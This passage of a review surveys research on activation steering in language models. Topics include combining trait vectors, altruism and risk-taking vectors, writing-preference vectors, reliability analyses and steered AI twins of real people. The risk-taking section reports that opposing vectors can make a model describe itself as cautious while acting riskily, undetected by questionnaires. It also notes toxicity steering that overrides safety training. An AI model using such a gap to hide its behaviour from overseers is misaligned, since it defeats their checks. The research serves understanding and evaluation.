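Zeng and colleagues ran the widest test of combinations, using vectors they made for 19 traits, including the Big Five, sarcasm and optimism. They steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 possible pairs, adding both vectors at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5. They counted a pair as combining well if both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. Of the 171 pairs, 64 combined well, 67 had one trait that dominated the other, and 40 had both traits drop by more than 20 points.

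All 40 failures were among the 120 pairs in which the model normally shows neither trait, a failure rate of one third. When the model normally shows at least one of the traits, the worst outcome was that the other trait got lost. Two vectors at full strength disturb the activations more than one does, so some failures may be due to the size of the combined disturbance rather than a clash between traits. Adding random vectors of the same size would have shown how many, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this. Some pairs, such as humorous and somber, are also hard for anyone to combine.

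Adding trait vectors together seems to work when the steering is moderate and the model doesn't already associate the traits with each other, roughly the conditions Feng and colleagues tested. It is unreliable for strong steering or unusual combinations of traits.

### Vectors made for a combination

Another option is to make a new vector for the combination itself. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, using eight functions from the psychologist Carl Jung's theory. These are thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form. The theory lacks the empirical support that the Big Five have, and the researchers use it only for labels.

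One study collected self-descriptions of more than 2,100 fictional characters, had a model play each one and fill in a questionnaire, and recorded its scores on all eight Jungian cognitive functions. To make a single vector for introverted thinking (checking logic) and extraverted intuition (exploring possibilities), the study added each character's scores on the two functions, then subtracted the average activation of the ten characters with the lowest totals from that of the ten with the highest. Applying this vector to Llama 3.1 8B changed its scores on both functions.

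To see whether a sum of single vectors would have given the same direction, they looked for the best weights in

u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

where u₁₂ is the vector for the combination, u₁ and u₂ are the single vectors, and r is whatever they can't explain. All three vectors have length 1. For thinking and intuition, the weights were 0.93 and 0.25 and the length of r was 0.37. Over 12 combinations, r had an average length of 0.38 on Llama, 0.35 on Qwen3-8B and 0.19 on Gemma 3 4B. With unrelated combinations it was about twice as long.

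Zai and colleagues call these leftovers substantial, but measuring them by length makes them look larger than they are. The squared lengths of the explained and leftover parts add up to 1, and 0.38 squared is about 0.14, so the single vectors account for roughly 86% of a typical combination on Llama and 96% on Gemma. The exception was introverted sensing with extraverted intuition, with about 40% unexplained on every model. Some of the leftover is probably noise, because each vector comes from only 20 characters.

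The study therefore doesn't show that combinations of traits need their own vectors. Showing that would require testing whether the fitted sum steers worse than the direct vector, which Zai and colleagues leave for later work.

### Generosity in games

The questionnaires in these studies record how a model describes itself. Whether steering changes its decisions is a separate matter, which Sun and Zhang examined with games from experimental economics. They made an altruism vector from Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, then had the model play six games and give brief reasons for its choices. They compared three measures:

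- GPT-4.1-mini's rating of how altruistic the answer was, from 0 to 100.
- The projection a·v, where a is the average activation over the answer and v is the altruism vector. It is larger when the activation points further in the altruistic direction.
- The choice itself, such as how many of 100 dollars to give away.

Without steering, instructions to be altruistic raised both the ratings and the projections. Instructions to be selfish gave about the same results as no instructions. Either the model is selfish by default in these games, or selfishness isn't simply the opposite direction from altruism. The projection is most useful in tests without steering, because steering raises it whatever the model writes.

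Steering changed the model's choices. In the Dictator Game, where the other player has no say, the model gave away 15 dollars on average without steering and 55 at a strength of 3. Its reasoning also changed, using words such as "kind" instead of "utility". Negative steering worked poorly, and below a strength of −2 the model's offers rose again in two of the games.

Steering often changed what the model said more than what it did. In a game about compensating someone for a past loss, the altruism rating tripled between steering strengths of 0 and 5, while the amount offered rose by only half. With a forgiveness vector, the two moved in opposite directions. In a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust, stronger steering made the model talk at length about rebuilding confidence but send less money, around 30 dollars, as a cautious first step. The judge rated these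 responses as very forgiving, so someone relying only on its ratings would have concluded that the steering worked.

### Self-report and risky choices

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the gap between what models say about themselves and how they behave more systematically. They made risk-taking vectors in nine ways and added each to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models played two games, one about turning over cards and one about pumping up a balloon, where going further brings more reward and more risk of losing it. Separately, the models answered two questionnaires, on general personality and willingness to take particular risks.

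The nine methods drew on four kinds of material:

- Instructions for a game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible" (two methods).
- The model's own choices in a game, contrasting situations where it took more risk with those where it took less (two methods).
- Descriptions of a risk-taking person, without any mention of the games (three methods, including the persona-vector recipe).
- Big Five profiles typical of risk-takers, without any mention of risk (two methods).

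Any large enough vector will disturb a model's answers, so the researchers also added random vectors of the same size. They measured how far each result was from the random vectors' average effect, in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects, and counted only results more than 3.5 standard deviations away in the intended direction.

| Source of the vector | Median effect on choices | Choice tests passed | Median effect on self-report |
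|---|---|---|---|
| Game instructions | 6.2 | 11 of 16 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 16 of 16 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 0 of 24 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 0 of 16 | 8.9 |

Vectors made from descriptions of a personality changed what the models reported about themselves, passing 31 of 40 self-report tests, but had no detectable effect on their choices. Vectors made from choices changed the models' choices, with no detectable effect on their self-reports. Strengths up to eight times higher didn't change this pattern.

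The studies of combined traits rely on the model's descriptions of itself, which limits what they can show. Hoppe and colleagues had the model write short sentences about itself in response to questionnaire statements, and Zai and colleagues had it rate such statements from 1 to 5. The rewritten questionnaire in PERSONA comes closer to measuring behaviour because the model responds to a situation, but the model still only describes what it would do.

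Sun and Zhang's altruism vector did change choices, although it was made in much the same way. One possible reason is that their moral dilemmas were about giving away money and time, so the vector may have included something close to the decision in the game. Their model also wrote out its reasons, and generous reasons could have influenced the number it chose. Kocielnik and colleagues read the probabilities of the possible answers directly, without any written reasoning.

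Vectors made from game instructions seemed to affect both self-report and choices, but much of their effect on choices came from cues other than risk. For example, an instruction to flip as many cards as possible also pushes the model towards large quantities in general. When the researchers removed 12 directions representing such cues, these vectors kept only 32% of their effect on choices, compared with 74% for vectors made from the model's own choices. However, the choice-based vectors kept just 7% of their effect on the other game, so they seem to capture bold play in one game. None of the nine methods produced a general taste for risk.

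The directions for self-report and for choices were also nearly perpendicular. Removing from the choice vectors everything they shared with the self-report vectors left 92% to 97% of their effect. The researchers could therefore combine one of each:

v = (1 − w)B ± wS

Vector B changes a model's behaviour and vector S changes its self-report. The two are combined using a weight, w, that sets the balance between them, and the result is rescaled to length 1. When the vectors were added, choices and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When one was subtracted from the other, choices and self-report moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks, and a questionnaire would not reveal this.

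## Thirty-six writing preferences and why some resist steering

Big Five traits are broad, but people who want writing help often ask for something narrower, such as bullet points or a formal tone. Subbiah and colleagues at Columbia University tested how far the persona-vector method extends to such requests. They made vectors for 36 writing preferences, applied them to new tasks, and combined up to four at once.

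### Tuning a vector for each preference

The preferences come from PLUME, a benchmark of summaries and emails written for invented users. Nearly all of these users have four compatible preferences. The user who reads news summaries, for example, wants a step-by-step structure, a simile, ampersands in place of "and", and the style of a children's book. PLUME normally requires a model to infer such preferences from samples of the user's writing. Subbiah and colleagues skipped that step and gave each preference its own vector. They computed each vector from answers to everyday questions, such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?", written with and without the preference.

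They worked with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tuned the layer and strength separately for every vector:

1. Try strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at layers 16 and 20, each on the same kind of question, with five questions picked at random.
2. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, keep the one with the highest trait expression.
3. Try strengths up to 0.5 higher and lower in steps of 0.1, and choose again by the same rule.

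The search stops early if trait expression reaches 90 with acceptable coherence. Otherwise it tries 20 settings, which requires 100 answers per preference, or 3,600 per model. An LLM judge gives each answer two scores. Earlier work with persona vectors generally accepted coherence scores as low as 50, but the researchers raised the minimum to exclude repetitive text. Their rule tends to select the strongest steering that keeps the text acceptably coherent, which causes problems when a second vector is added.

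### Which preferences worked

The first test used the same kind of question and the same judge as the tuning, so it measured the vectors under the conditions most favorable to them. Six preferences were among the ten most effective on both models, and another six were among the ten least effective on both.

| Among the best on both models | Among the worst on both models |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Rhyme |
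| Step-by-step structure | Screenplay |
| Formal tone | Third-person narration |
| Informal tone | Questions and answers |
| Capitals for emphasis | Conditional expressions (if/then) |
| Rhetorical questions | Style of a tweet |

Six preferences appear in both top tens. About three would be expected by chance if the two rankings were unrelated, so the overlap suggests that some preferences are easier to steer whatever the model. But emoji worked well only on Qwen, and onomatopoeia only on Llama. When steering failed, Qwen more often wrote incoherent text, while Llama more often wrote readable text that ignored the preference.

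Subbiah and colleagues think steering works best for qualities that affect a whole text and that models already tend to produce. Rhyme fits this explanation because a line ending in "moon" needs a word like "soon", while a line ending in "cat" needs a word like "hat". A fixed vector adds the same push both times, so it might make verse more likely but can't produce the right rhyme each time.

Other preferences fit this pattern less well. Emphasis in capitals steered reliably even though it affects only a few words, while if/then sentences, which are fairly conventional, did not steer reliably. Third-person narration may have failed because an answer about coffee has no characters to narrate. Steering probably depends both on how familiar the preference is to the model and on whether it has a natural place in the answer, but the study didn't separate these factors.

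### Moving the vectors to summaries and emails

PLUME's own tasks were a harder test. The models wrote 125 summaries and 100 emails from source texts such as film reviews, forum posts and scientific papers, and GPT-4o rated how well each one met a preference on a scale from −2 to 2.

Many vectors did much better or worse than in the first test. Headers and second-person narration transferred poorly on both models, while tweet style, which had been one of the worst preferences, improved a lot. More preferences lost strength in summaries than in emails. The researchers suggest that summaries are impersonal, so writing them in a distinctive style may be unnatural for a model.

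Some of the loss may have occurred because the judge and the rating scale changed along with the task, or because a setting chosen for its high score on five questions will usually score lower on new material. Neither explains why tweets improved, but a short summary may be closer to a tweet than an answer about how to get better at public speaking is. Subbiah and colleagues also warn that a direction found on short questions may be unreliable for other kinds of text, which would be a problem for researchers who use such vectors to detect traits in training data.

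### Four ways to combine vectors

Write v̂ for a vector v scaled to length 1. The study compared four ways of applying two vectors, v₁ and v₂, with their tuned strengths α₁ and α₂:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove from the second vector whatever it shares with the first, then add both. h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂(v₂ − (v₂·v̂₁)v̂₁)
- **Different layers:** add α₁v₁ at the first vector's best layer and α₂v₂ at the second's. If both have the same best layer, the second moves down by one.
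- **Tuned mean:** add the average. h' = h + (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂)/2
- **Unit norm:** scale both vectors to length 1, average them and multiply by one shared strength. h' = h + α(v̂₁ + v̂₂)/2

Orthogonalising and the tuned mean require the two vectors to have the same best layer. For other pairs, the researchers used different layers, so the first three methods are identical on some pairs. For unit norm, they tested both layers and set α to twice the average length of the steering vectors at each. This gave α values of 30 and 58 for Qwen and 4 and 8 for Llama.

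As a toy example, let v₁ = (2,0) and v₂ = (3,4), with lengths 2 and 5, and set both tuned strengths to 1.

- Orthogonalising turns v₂ into (0,4), and the sum is (2,4).
- The tuned mean is (2.5,2), which pushes 2.5 units in the direction of v₁ and 3.1 in the direction of v₂, because the longer vector counts for more.
- Unit norm with α = 7 gives 7 × ((1,0) + (0.6,0.8))/2 = (5.6,2.8), which pushes 5.6 units in both directions.

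The next table shows results for pairs of preferences on the original questions. A single tuned vector produced an average trait expression of about 76 on Qwen and 72 on Llama.

| Model and method | Trait expression | Change from single vectors | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, orthogonalised | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen, different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen, tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
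| Qwen, unit norm at layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen, unit norm at layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama, orthogonalised | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama, different layers | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama, tuned mean | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama, unit norm at layer 16 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama, unit norm at layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression, and only unit norm kept coherence above 75. Unit norm at layer 20 was the best compromise across the two models, although its coherence on Qwen was barely above 75. It also produced stronger expression of one preference than the other, by about 13 points, but that gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

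Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors at different layers amplify each other, whereas a model can balance vectors that enter at the same layer. But orthogonalising also used a single layer where possible, and it had the lowest coherence on Qwen. The total size of the push seems a likelier explanation. Tuning had already brought many vectors close to the point where text breaks down, so two of them at full strength would often go past it. Unit norm doesn't use the tuned strengths, which could be as high as 5.5. When two vectors are perpendicular, it gives each about the same push as a typical vector at a strength of 1.

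The researchers then combined up to four preferences on the summaries and emails, which is the realistic case for PLUME's users. With every method, trait expression fell as they added vectors. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2, so on average those methods' texts didn't meet the user's preferences at all. Unit norm at layer 20 balanced expression and coherence best on Qwen, and the tuned mean did so on Llama.

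With unit norm, coherence rose as the number of preferences grew, which simple geometry can explain. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 1/√n and pushes only 1/n in each of their directions. Going from two preferences to four therefore shrinks the total push by 29% and halves each preference's share. Doubling α would restore the shares but make the total push 41% larger than it was with two. The researchers conclude that α probably needs retuning whenever the number of preferences changes. They didn't compare steering with the obvious alternative, a prompt that lists the four preferences.

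### Why small additions are predictable

A standard approximation from calculus helps explain why a vector can work at one strength and fail at a higher one, and why two good vectors can fail together. Du and colleagues give it in their paper on FleetPilot. Let F stand for everything the model computes after the steering point, from the activation h to the scores for the next word, and let δ be the added vector, αv. Then

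F(h + δ) = F(h) + Jδ + O(‖δ‖²)

J, the Jacobian, is a table of how fast each word's score changes as each number in h changes. The term Jδ behaves as steering assumes. Doubling δ doubles it, and the effect of adding two vectors is the sum of their separate effects, because J(δ₁ + δ₂) = Jδ₁ + Jδ₂. The last term is the rest of the change in the scores. For small δ, it is at most a constant times the squared length of δ, so making δ ten times smaller makes this bound a hundred times smaller.

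Suppose the activation is a single number and one word's score is F(h) = 3h − h². At h = 0 the score rises three times as fast as h, so J = 3.

| Added δ | Change predicted by Jδ | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | −4 |

The prediction is nearly exact for the smallest addition but has the wrong sign for the largest. Combining vectors fails in the same way. One addition of 1.5 raises the score by 2.25, but two together leave it at its original value.

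J also depends on h. A small increase in h raises the score at h = 0 but lowers it at h = 2, so the same vector can work for one request and backfire for another, even at low strength.

The approximation requires F to be smooth near h, and it doesn't specify the steering strength at which the last term starts to matter. Du and colleagues note that the approximation doesn't establish that the model is linear overall or guarantee that behaviour changes steadily with strength. The approximation also describes one step of the computation with everything else held fixed, but small effects can build up over a whole text.

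### From invented facts to repeated words

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025; final version at EACL 2026) studied how free text changes as steering strength increases. They steered summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers towards a topic, a sentiment, simpler or harder language, or toxicity. They tested 13 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, at strengths from −5 to 5. Each vector was the average difference over 100 pairs of texts.

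Topic, sentiment and reading difficulty responded well at moderate strengths. At strengths beyond 2 in either direction, the summaries got substantially worse. The models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events missing from the article. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Sentiment vectors led to more invention than reading-difficulty vectors, presumably because simplifying a sentence doesn't require changing its facts. Once the text had broken down, the steered quality could suffer too. In one test on topic, the scores rose up to a strength of 2 but were lower at 5.

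Toxicity was the worst case. Llama 3 8B produced almost no toxic text until the steering strength reached 2, but the quality of its summaries was already falling above 1. By the time the vector was strong enough to override the model's safety training, the output was often just toxic words repeated in a loop. In all these tests, output quality fell less in larger models at the same strengths.

Braun and colleagues think that strong steering moves activations outside the range that later layers can handle. This is plausible given how an averaged vector is built. A strength of 1 moves an activation by the full distance between the average example without the quality and the average example with it. A neutral text probably starts between the two, so a strength of 2 moves it well past the average example with the quality.

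This explains why quality falls but not why the text loops. One likely reason for the looping is that the vector favours the same words at every step. If it adds five points to the score of "great", it multiplies that word's odds relative to an unaffected word by about 150. Once the model has written "great" a few times, the repetition may also encourage more. Diallo and colleagues' readers found the text less comprehensible at high strengths, so the damage isn't limited to automatic metrics.

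One way to keep the addition small is to skip tokens that don't need it. Braun and colleagues measured how far each activation already lay in the target direction, and added the vector only if the activation was not already beyond the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the steering effect.

The second is to combine the vector with a prompt. On Gemma 3 12B, a vector with a matching instruction produced a large shift in sentiment at a strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed about 1.5. The combination gave the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths, but it made the loss of quality worse at high strengths. Prompting alone hardly affected quality. It gave weaker control than steering on small models and about the same on larger ones.

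### How often a vector works backwards

Average scores can hide failures on individual requests. Braun studied these failures in a master's thesis posted in February 2026, which extends the 2025 workshop paper *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues. Braun tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, unrelated to PLUME's 36 preferences. Each set measures one behaviour, such as impatience (would the model prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week?).

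For every question, Braun compared the scores of the two possible answers with and without steering. The effect of the vector is

Δm = (score of target answer − score of other answer, steered) − (the same difference, unsteered)

A negative Δm means that steering made the target answer less likely relative to the other one, though the model's choice may stay the same. This happened on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets of questions, and the average ranged from 29% to 43% across the seven ways Braun tried of writing the examples. In the six sets that steered worst, Δm was negative on about half the questions. In the six that steered best, it was negative on between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on how Braun wrote the examples.

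Two geometric properties of the examples predicted which behaviours could be steered well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the difference within each pair of examples and the steering vector. If two pairs have the differences (3,1) and (3,−1), the steering vector is their average, (3,0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (1,3) and (1,−3) are just as long, but their larger components cancel, so their average is only (1,0) and each has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with it.

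The real vectors showed this cancellation. For the behaviours that steered best, a typical difference within a pair was about twice as long as the average vector, and for the worst it was more than four times as long. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine with the average vector would be about 0.5 for the best behaviours and less than 0.25 for the worst. Even for the best, a typical difference would then point about 60 degrees away from the average vector. Relative to their average, the lengths of the differences varied by similar amounts for behaviours that were easy and hard to steer, which suggests that the main problem is inconsistent direction.

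The other property is separability. Braun placed every example on the line through the two averages and calculated

d' = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((variance⁺ + variance⁻)/2)

d' is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their typical spread. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups, d' is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d' is 1, and 31% of the positive examples lie on the negative side of the midpoint, assuming the values follow a bell curve. Higher values of both properties went with larger average effects and fewer reversals.

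A researcher can calculate these measures from the examples before generating any steered text, which could save effort. However, Braun also found that adding an instruction to the examples, either to show the behaviour or to avoid it, made the differences agree much more but did not make the vectors steer more reliably. With the instruction, ten pairs were enough for a stable vector for most behaviours. Because the instruction is the same for every pair, it may add a shared difference that has little to do with how the model behaves when the instruction is absent. High agreement may therefore be a poor sign that steering will work in the persona-vector recipe, which also contrasts opposing instructions.

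The seven kinds of example produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer with all seven. Braun concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better examples won't fix it. The evidence is a correlation measured in one older model as it chose between two answers. Subbiah and colleagues didn't measure either property for their writing preferences, so we don't know whether rhyme and screenplays resist steering for the same reason.

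*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) also addresses why a vector works on one input and fails on the next. It proposes a central axis surrounded by sectors, only some of which are sensitive to steering, instead of a single global direction.

### One vector for four tasks

All these failures involve vectors that researchers meant to be useful. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a note published in November, Hewitt (2026) instead deliberately built vectors that break the expected rules for scaling and adding vectors. In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v and four strengths so that adding α₁v, α₂v, α₃v or α₄v steers a common language model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. In the second, v₁ and v₂ each steer towards their own task, but v₁ + v₂ steers towards a third task unrelated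 to either.

The results contradict two ideas that often accompany the linear representation hypothesis: that a larger multiple of a direction means more of the same feature, and that adding directions combines their features. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts, but objects to relying on linear behavior when interpreting a model or trying to make it safe.

Simple parts are enough to produce such behaviour. Let x be the amount added along one direction, and let ReLU replace negative numbers with zero, as many networks do. The expression

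ReLU(x − 1) − 2ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

equals 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 5. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 4, 5 and 6 gives an expression that equals 0 at x = 2 and 1 at x = 5. If the first expression triggers one task and the second another, the strength decides which task the model performs. Similarly, ReLU(a + b − 1) stays at 0 when either a or b is 1 and the other is 0, but equals 1 when both are 1, so it responds only to the sum. Hewitt's vectors may exploit something more complicated, but none of this conflicts with the local approximation. If Jδ had dominated all the way to the largest strength, the model would have done more of the first task instead of switching to another.

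Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them in steps until they had the intended effects. This proves that such vectors exist in ordinary models, but not that they are common. Nobody would expect a vector averaged from examples to switch tasks at four chosen strengths by accident. Hewitt anticipates the reply that averaged vectors are more natural, and answers that an average of activations is an odd object too and that trained vectors steer better with less damage to the text. Anyone who relies on the distinction should define naturalness and show that the definition rules out the counterexamples.

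The distinction matters in practice even without such a definition. Training a vector for one task at one strength doesn't constrain what it does at half or double that strength, or when combined with another vector. A developer who attaches a trained vector to a slider should therefore test the slider's whole range and every combination that users can select.

There is direct evidence that averaged vectors behave more predictably. In Braun and colleagues' summaries, sentiment scores rose steadily with steering strength, and the vectors generally didn't change the other measured qualities, although steering towards toxicity also made the sentiment more negative. When Feng and colleagues added personality vectors together, the sums had close to the predicted effect at moderate strengths. When Subbiah and colleagues combined averaged vectors, the failures they measured were weaker expression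 and broken text. But their judges scored only coherence and the requested preferences, so a fluent text with some unrelated new quality would have been recorded only as a failure to express those preferences.

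## Simulated conversations between AI twins of 710 people

Ye and colleagues measured whether steering made simulations of real people more accurate, whereas most of the studies so far scored steered text for a style, a trait or coherence. In November 2026 they reported on AI twins of 710 people who had talked to a stranger in a recorded video call. Each twin was a language model that imitated one of these people. Pairs of twins simulated the calls, and the researchers checked how well the simulations predicted whether the two real people had liked each other. Giving each twin a vector trained on the speech of the person it imitated made the predictions worse.

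### The recordings and the twins

*The CANDOR corpus* (Reece, Cooney and colleagues, 2023) contains recordings of 1,656 video calls between 1,456 people living in the United States. The researchers paired strangers based only on when they were free, told them to imagine they had just met at a social event, and asked them to talk for at least 25 minutes. Afterwards, each person filled in a survey that asked, among other questions, how much they liked their partner on a scale from 1 to 7.

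Many people took part in several calls, so Ye and colleagues could build a person's twin from some calls and test it on another. They set aside 355 calls for testing, with nobody appearing in more than one. Each twin was the open model Qwen3.8-27B with a persona card in its prompt. The card gave the person's age, sex, education and Big Five self-ratings, followed by three excerpts of about 400 words each from the person's other calls, with names and places masked. The prompt also included an instruction to talk like the person in the excerpts.

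The twins in each pair then took turns speaking, each with access only to its own card, and every pair had four conversations. After each conversation, the model answered the survey question about liking once for each twin. Each rating was the average of the numbers 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the model gave each number. For example, if the model gave 4 and 5 a probability of one half each, the rating was 4.5. The researchers averaged the ratings over both twins and all four conversations, then compared the result with the average of the two real people's ratings.

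The comparison uses Spearman's ρ, the correlation between two rankings. It is 1 if the simulations and the real ratings put the 355 pairs in the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. High values are unlikely because people liked almost everyone they met (the average rating was 6.0) and a transcript leaves out voices and faces. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, had four models rate how successful the real CANDOR calls were. The best correlation with the participants' own accounts was 0.32 from audio and 0.28 from transcripts.

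### Four kinds of twin, two rounds

Ye and colleagues tried two ways of making a twin talk more like the person it simulates. One was a LoRA adapter shared by all the twins and trained on what the participants said in the excerpts. The other was a steering vector for each person, added at layer 31 and limited to 10% of the typical size of the activations. Each vector combined a part learned for that person with a part computed from their Big Five scores, and was trained on their own excerpts. In the two-by-two design, a twin had the adapter, the vector, both or neither (the base twin).

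Before the first round, the researchers fixed the pairs, the materials, the analysis and the main comparison, which was between twins with both additions and base twins. They sealed the predictions before loading the real ratings. The conversations lasted 40 turns, and each kind of twin rated its own conversations.

This round exposed problems with the procedure. Forty turns covered only the opening of a 25-minute call. The adapter also made ratings less consistent across repeated conversations between the same pair. Agreement was 0.51 without the adapter and about 0.1 with it, where 1 means identical ratings.

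For the second round, the researchers retrained the vectors, let conversations run to 1,300 words or 120 turns, and generated all 5,680 conversations again. The unmodified base model then rated every conversation, using the person's card. This round is exploratory because the researchers had already seen the real ratings when they designed it and didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

### Worse predictions with personal steering

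The table gives ρ for each kind of twin. The intervals come from recalculating each difference on random resamples of the pairs, and a difference whose interval excludes zero is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The last column is the share of second-round conversations in which a speaker repeated a whole sentence of four or more words.

| Conversation | ρ, round 1 | ρ, round 2 | Difference from base twin, round 2 (95% interval) | Repeated sentence |
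|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base twin | 0.231 | 0.277 | | 6% |
| Shared adapter | 0.206 | 0.129 | −0.148 (−0.263 to −0.030) | 74% |
| Personal vector | 0.133 | 0.004 | −0.273 (−0.398 to −0.142) | 38% |
| Adapter and vector | 0.154 | 0.094 | −0.183 (−0.294 to −0.066) | 69% |
| Real call | | 0.321 | | 0% |

In the pre-specified comparison, twins with both additions scored 0.077 lower than base twins, with an interval from −0.192 to 0.039. That round found no benefit from personalising the twins' speech, but it didn't establish harm. The evidence of harm comes from the exploratory round, where all three kinds of personalised twin did clearly worse than the base twin, and simulations with the vector alone had no predictive value.

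The base twins' ρ of 0.277 was not significantly below the 0.321 that the same model achieved from the real calls, cut to the same length. When the researchers substituted a conversation between two other people's twins, ρ fell to −0.038, so the prediction depended on what these particular twins said to each other. A simple statistical model that used questionnaires and each person's past ratings of other partners scored higher, at 0.330, although the simulated conversations contained some information that it lacked.

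Given only the persona card, the base model reached a ρ of 0.218. When it rated steered conversations with the same card, its predictions were worthless. Adding a steered conversation therefore made its predictions worse, at least on these point estimates.

Repetition may be part of the reason steered twins gave worse predictions than twins with the adapter, since strong steering favours the same words at every step. It can't be the whole reason, because twins with the adapter repeated themselves about twice as often. Steered twins also made long speeches, with a median of 18 words per turn, compared with 4 in the real calls. The ratings of steered conversations were not simply random, since ratings of repeat conversations between the same pair agreed at 0.33, not far below the base twins' 0.41. Some of that agreement could come from the card, which was the same each time, but the steered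 conversations may also have differed between pairs in consistent ways unrelated to how the real people got on.

Every personalised twin did worse in the second round, while the base twin improved. The reason is also unclear, because the researchers changed the vectors, the conversation length and the rating method at the same time. Longer conversations are a plausible cause, since a twin that falls into a loop can spoil more of the call.

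The adapter's failure is less surprising. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) trained adapters on forum posts and dialogues labelled by personality type. Three LLM judges tried to identify the intended personalities in 225 dialogues from each model. The trained models played the intended personalities no better than the original models did with a prompt, but the judges agreed too little with each other for this to be firm evidence.

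### How much of each vector was personal

Ye and colleagues found three faults in the steering vectors that neither the training loss nor routine checks of the output had revealed. They found the first by splitting each vector into parts and measuring how much of its energy (normally, its squared length) was specific to the person. In the first round, the personal part held 0.4% of the energy.

If a vector is scaled to length 1, its personal part has a length of √0.004, or about 0.06. If the rest of the vector were identical for everyone and the personal parts were perpendicular to it and to each other, any two people's vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.996, an angle of about 5 degrees. The twins would all have received practically the same push. StyleVector's user vectors may also be mostly shared, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much of each vector was personal.

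The way the researchers trained the vectors probably encouraged this. A direction that makes the model talk more like people on video calls in general would lower the training loss for all 710 people, so the loss would look good even if the vectors contained almost nothing specific to each person. However, 79% of the steered conversations ended up in loops.

After retraining, the personal part held most of the energy, but the predictions got worse. For twins with only the vector, ρ fell from 0.133 to 0.004. A more personal vector evidently doesn't guarantee better predictions, although other changes between the rounds make it hard to isolate the effect of retraining. The energy split can show that a vector is nearly the same for everyone, but a large personal part could still be noise or reflect the subjects someone happened to talk about.

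### A trait that moved the wrong way

The second fault was in the part of the vector computed from Big Five scores. Ye and colleagues steered the base model one unit up and one unit down on each trait and had it answer the IPIP-50, a standard questionnaire with ten statements for each trait, such as "I am the life of the party". Steering up should give a higher score than steering down, but averaged over the five traits, the score was 0.08 lower (interval −0.10 to −0.06). The effect is tiny but consistently in the wrong direction, and retraining did not correct it.

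One possible reason is that the researchers fitted this part of the vector to speech, not to questionnaires. A direction that makes an extravert's words more likely doesn't necessarily make the model agree that it is the life of the party. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar gap in risk-taking, where the directions for self-report and for choices were nearly perpendicular. The questionnaire result therefore shows that a slider labelled "extraversion" built on this vector would be unreliable, but not that the steered twins talked less like extraverts.

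A trait vector that changes a model's questionnaire answers may have little effect on a twin. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* describes a test in which Llama 3.3 70B had to choose, from ten statements about extraversion, the five that suited it best. Steering moved its choices from one extreme to the other. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength tested. Every twin in the CANDOR study had a character description in its prompt, including Big Five scores and samples of speech, which may have limited the effect of steering in the same way.

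### One's own vector, a stranger's and none

The third test is the most useful for anyone who builds vectors for individuals. For each of the 710 people, Ye and colleagues measured how well the model with the shared adapter predicted speech that was not used in training. They tested it with the person's own vector, with another person's vector, and with no vector. They used cross-entropy loss per token, where lower means better prediction.

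| Vector | Loss per token, compared with the person's own vector |
|---|---|
| Another person's | +0.0066 |
| None | +0.0001 |

Using a stranger's vector instead of the person's own made a typical token about 0.7% less likely. Using no vector made it about 0.01% less likely, a negligible difference. The same pattern held after retraining.

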